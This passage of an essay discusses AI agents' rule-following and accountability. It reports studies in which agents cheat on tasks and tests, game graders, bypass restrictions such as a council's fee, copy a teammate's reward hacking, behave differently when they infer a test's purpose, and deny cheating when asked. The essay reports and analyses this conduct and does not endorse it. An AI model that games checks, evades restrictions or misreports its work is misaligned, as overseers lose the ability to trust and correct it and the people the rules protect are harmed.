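In 1,000 tasks like these, the best model would cheat about eight times and the worst about 630 times. These rates may not hold in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Some apparent disregard for rules may therefore be a wrong guess about what the tester wants.

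A clear prohibition reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises with no warning, a short instruction not to cheat, or a long instruction that listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the long one. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the long instruction. Four models cheated more when told not to.

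An agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's work was labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled as rejected also copied it, so not all of the cheating can be defended as learning what the people in charge would allow.

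### Obstacles and ends

The General Problem Solver would have handled the council's fee in a similar way, because its method did not distinguish a flat battery from a locked door. An agent that treats a restriction as one more obstacle is doing means–ends reasoning without appraising the end or asking what the restriction is for. Customers value much of this behaviour. After two days with Claude Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "relentlessly proactive" and said it would use almost any trick it knew to reach its goal.

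All the models in the table calculate, but some cheat dozens of times as often as others, so it is hard to blame calculation itself, though Horkheimer might have seen such agents as instrumental reason in its purest form. The rates for Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The most likely explanation is training. A method that rewards a model for passing a check will also reward it for fooling the check, unless the developer notices. The models differ in other ways too, so the table can't show which part of training made the difference. Still, the results are mildly encouraging, because one step in the AI risk argument is that nobody can be confident of a capable agent's goals. The orthogonality thesis allows for both machines that respect restrictions and machines that don't, and developers seem to have some influence over which they get.

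A low cheating rate is not evidence that a model has judged whether its goals are worth pursuing, because training may only have given it a second goal, staying within limits, that usually outweighs finishing the task. A follower of Hume would say that honesty in people amounts to no more than this. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but Mowshowitz described it as pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Both can be true, because a model can follow every rule while aiming for a high score.

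Gray Swan's measure could not detect judgment, since an agent that always gave up at the first obstacle would get a perfect score of 0%. A test of judgment would have to include both restrictions that protect somebody and restrictions that are plainly mistakes, and count it as an error to bypass the first kind or give up at the second.

### Whose judgment

Anthropic mostly uses "judgment" to mean applying general principles to cases and weighing considerations against one another. Dreyfus would have recognised its comparison with experienced professionals who work without checklists. To some extent, Anthropic also includes judging ends, because it explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them and allows Claude to refuse work it considers wrong, even for Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft leave less of the judgment about ends to the model. Weizenbaum would probably have preferred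 their documents because they keep the choice of ends with people. Habermas would have asked which people make that choice, since Microsoft invited the public to comment on its draft but still makes the decision itself.

None of the three documents makes a model answerable in the way a parole board is. People trust a senior professional without a checklist partly because she can lose her licence, and Claude has no licence to lose. Answering for a decision also requires at least an honest account of it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating would not admit it when asked.

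In practice, the developer is at least partly accountable for what its model does. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in its cases and briefed the White House. The *Model Spec* assumes this accountability when it lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

The choice between rules and judgment affects how easily outsiders can hold a developer to account. If Microsoft's model evades the council's fee, the council only has to show that there was a rule and that the model went around it. If Claude evades the fee after weighing the considerations, the council has to argue that it weighed them badly. Yuval Shany, a law professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, thinks the constitution still helps outsiders do this, because they can use its definitions, examples and ranked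 priorities to interpret Claude's decisions. Courts already judge doctors by asking what a competent doctor would have done. They could ask the same about an agent, but would have to put the question to the company that trained it or the charity that used it.
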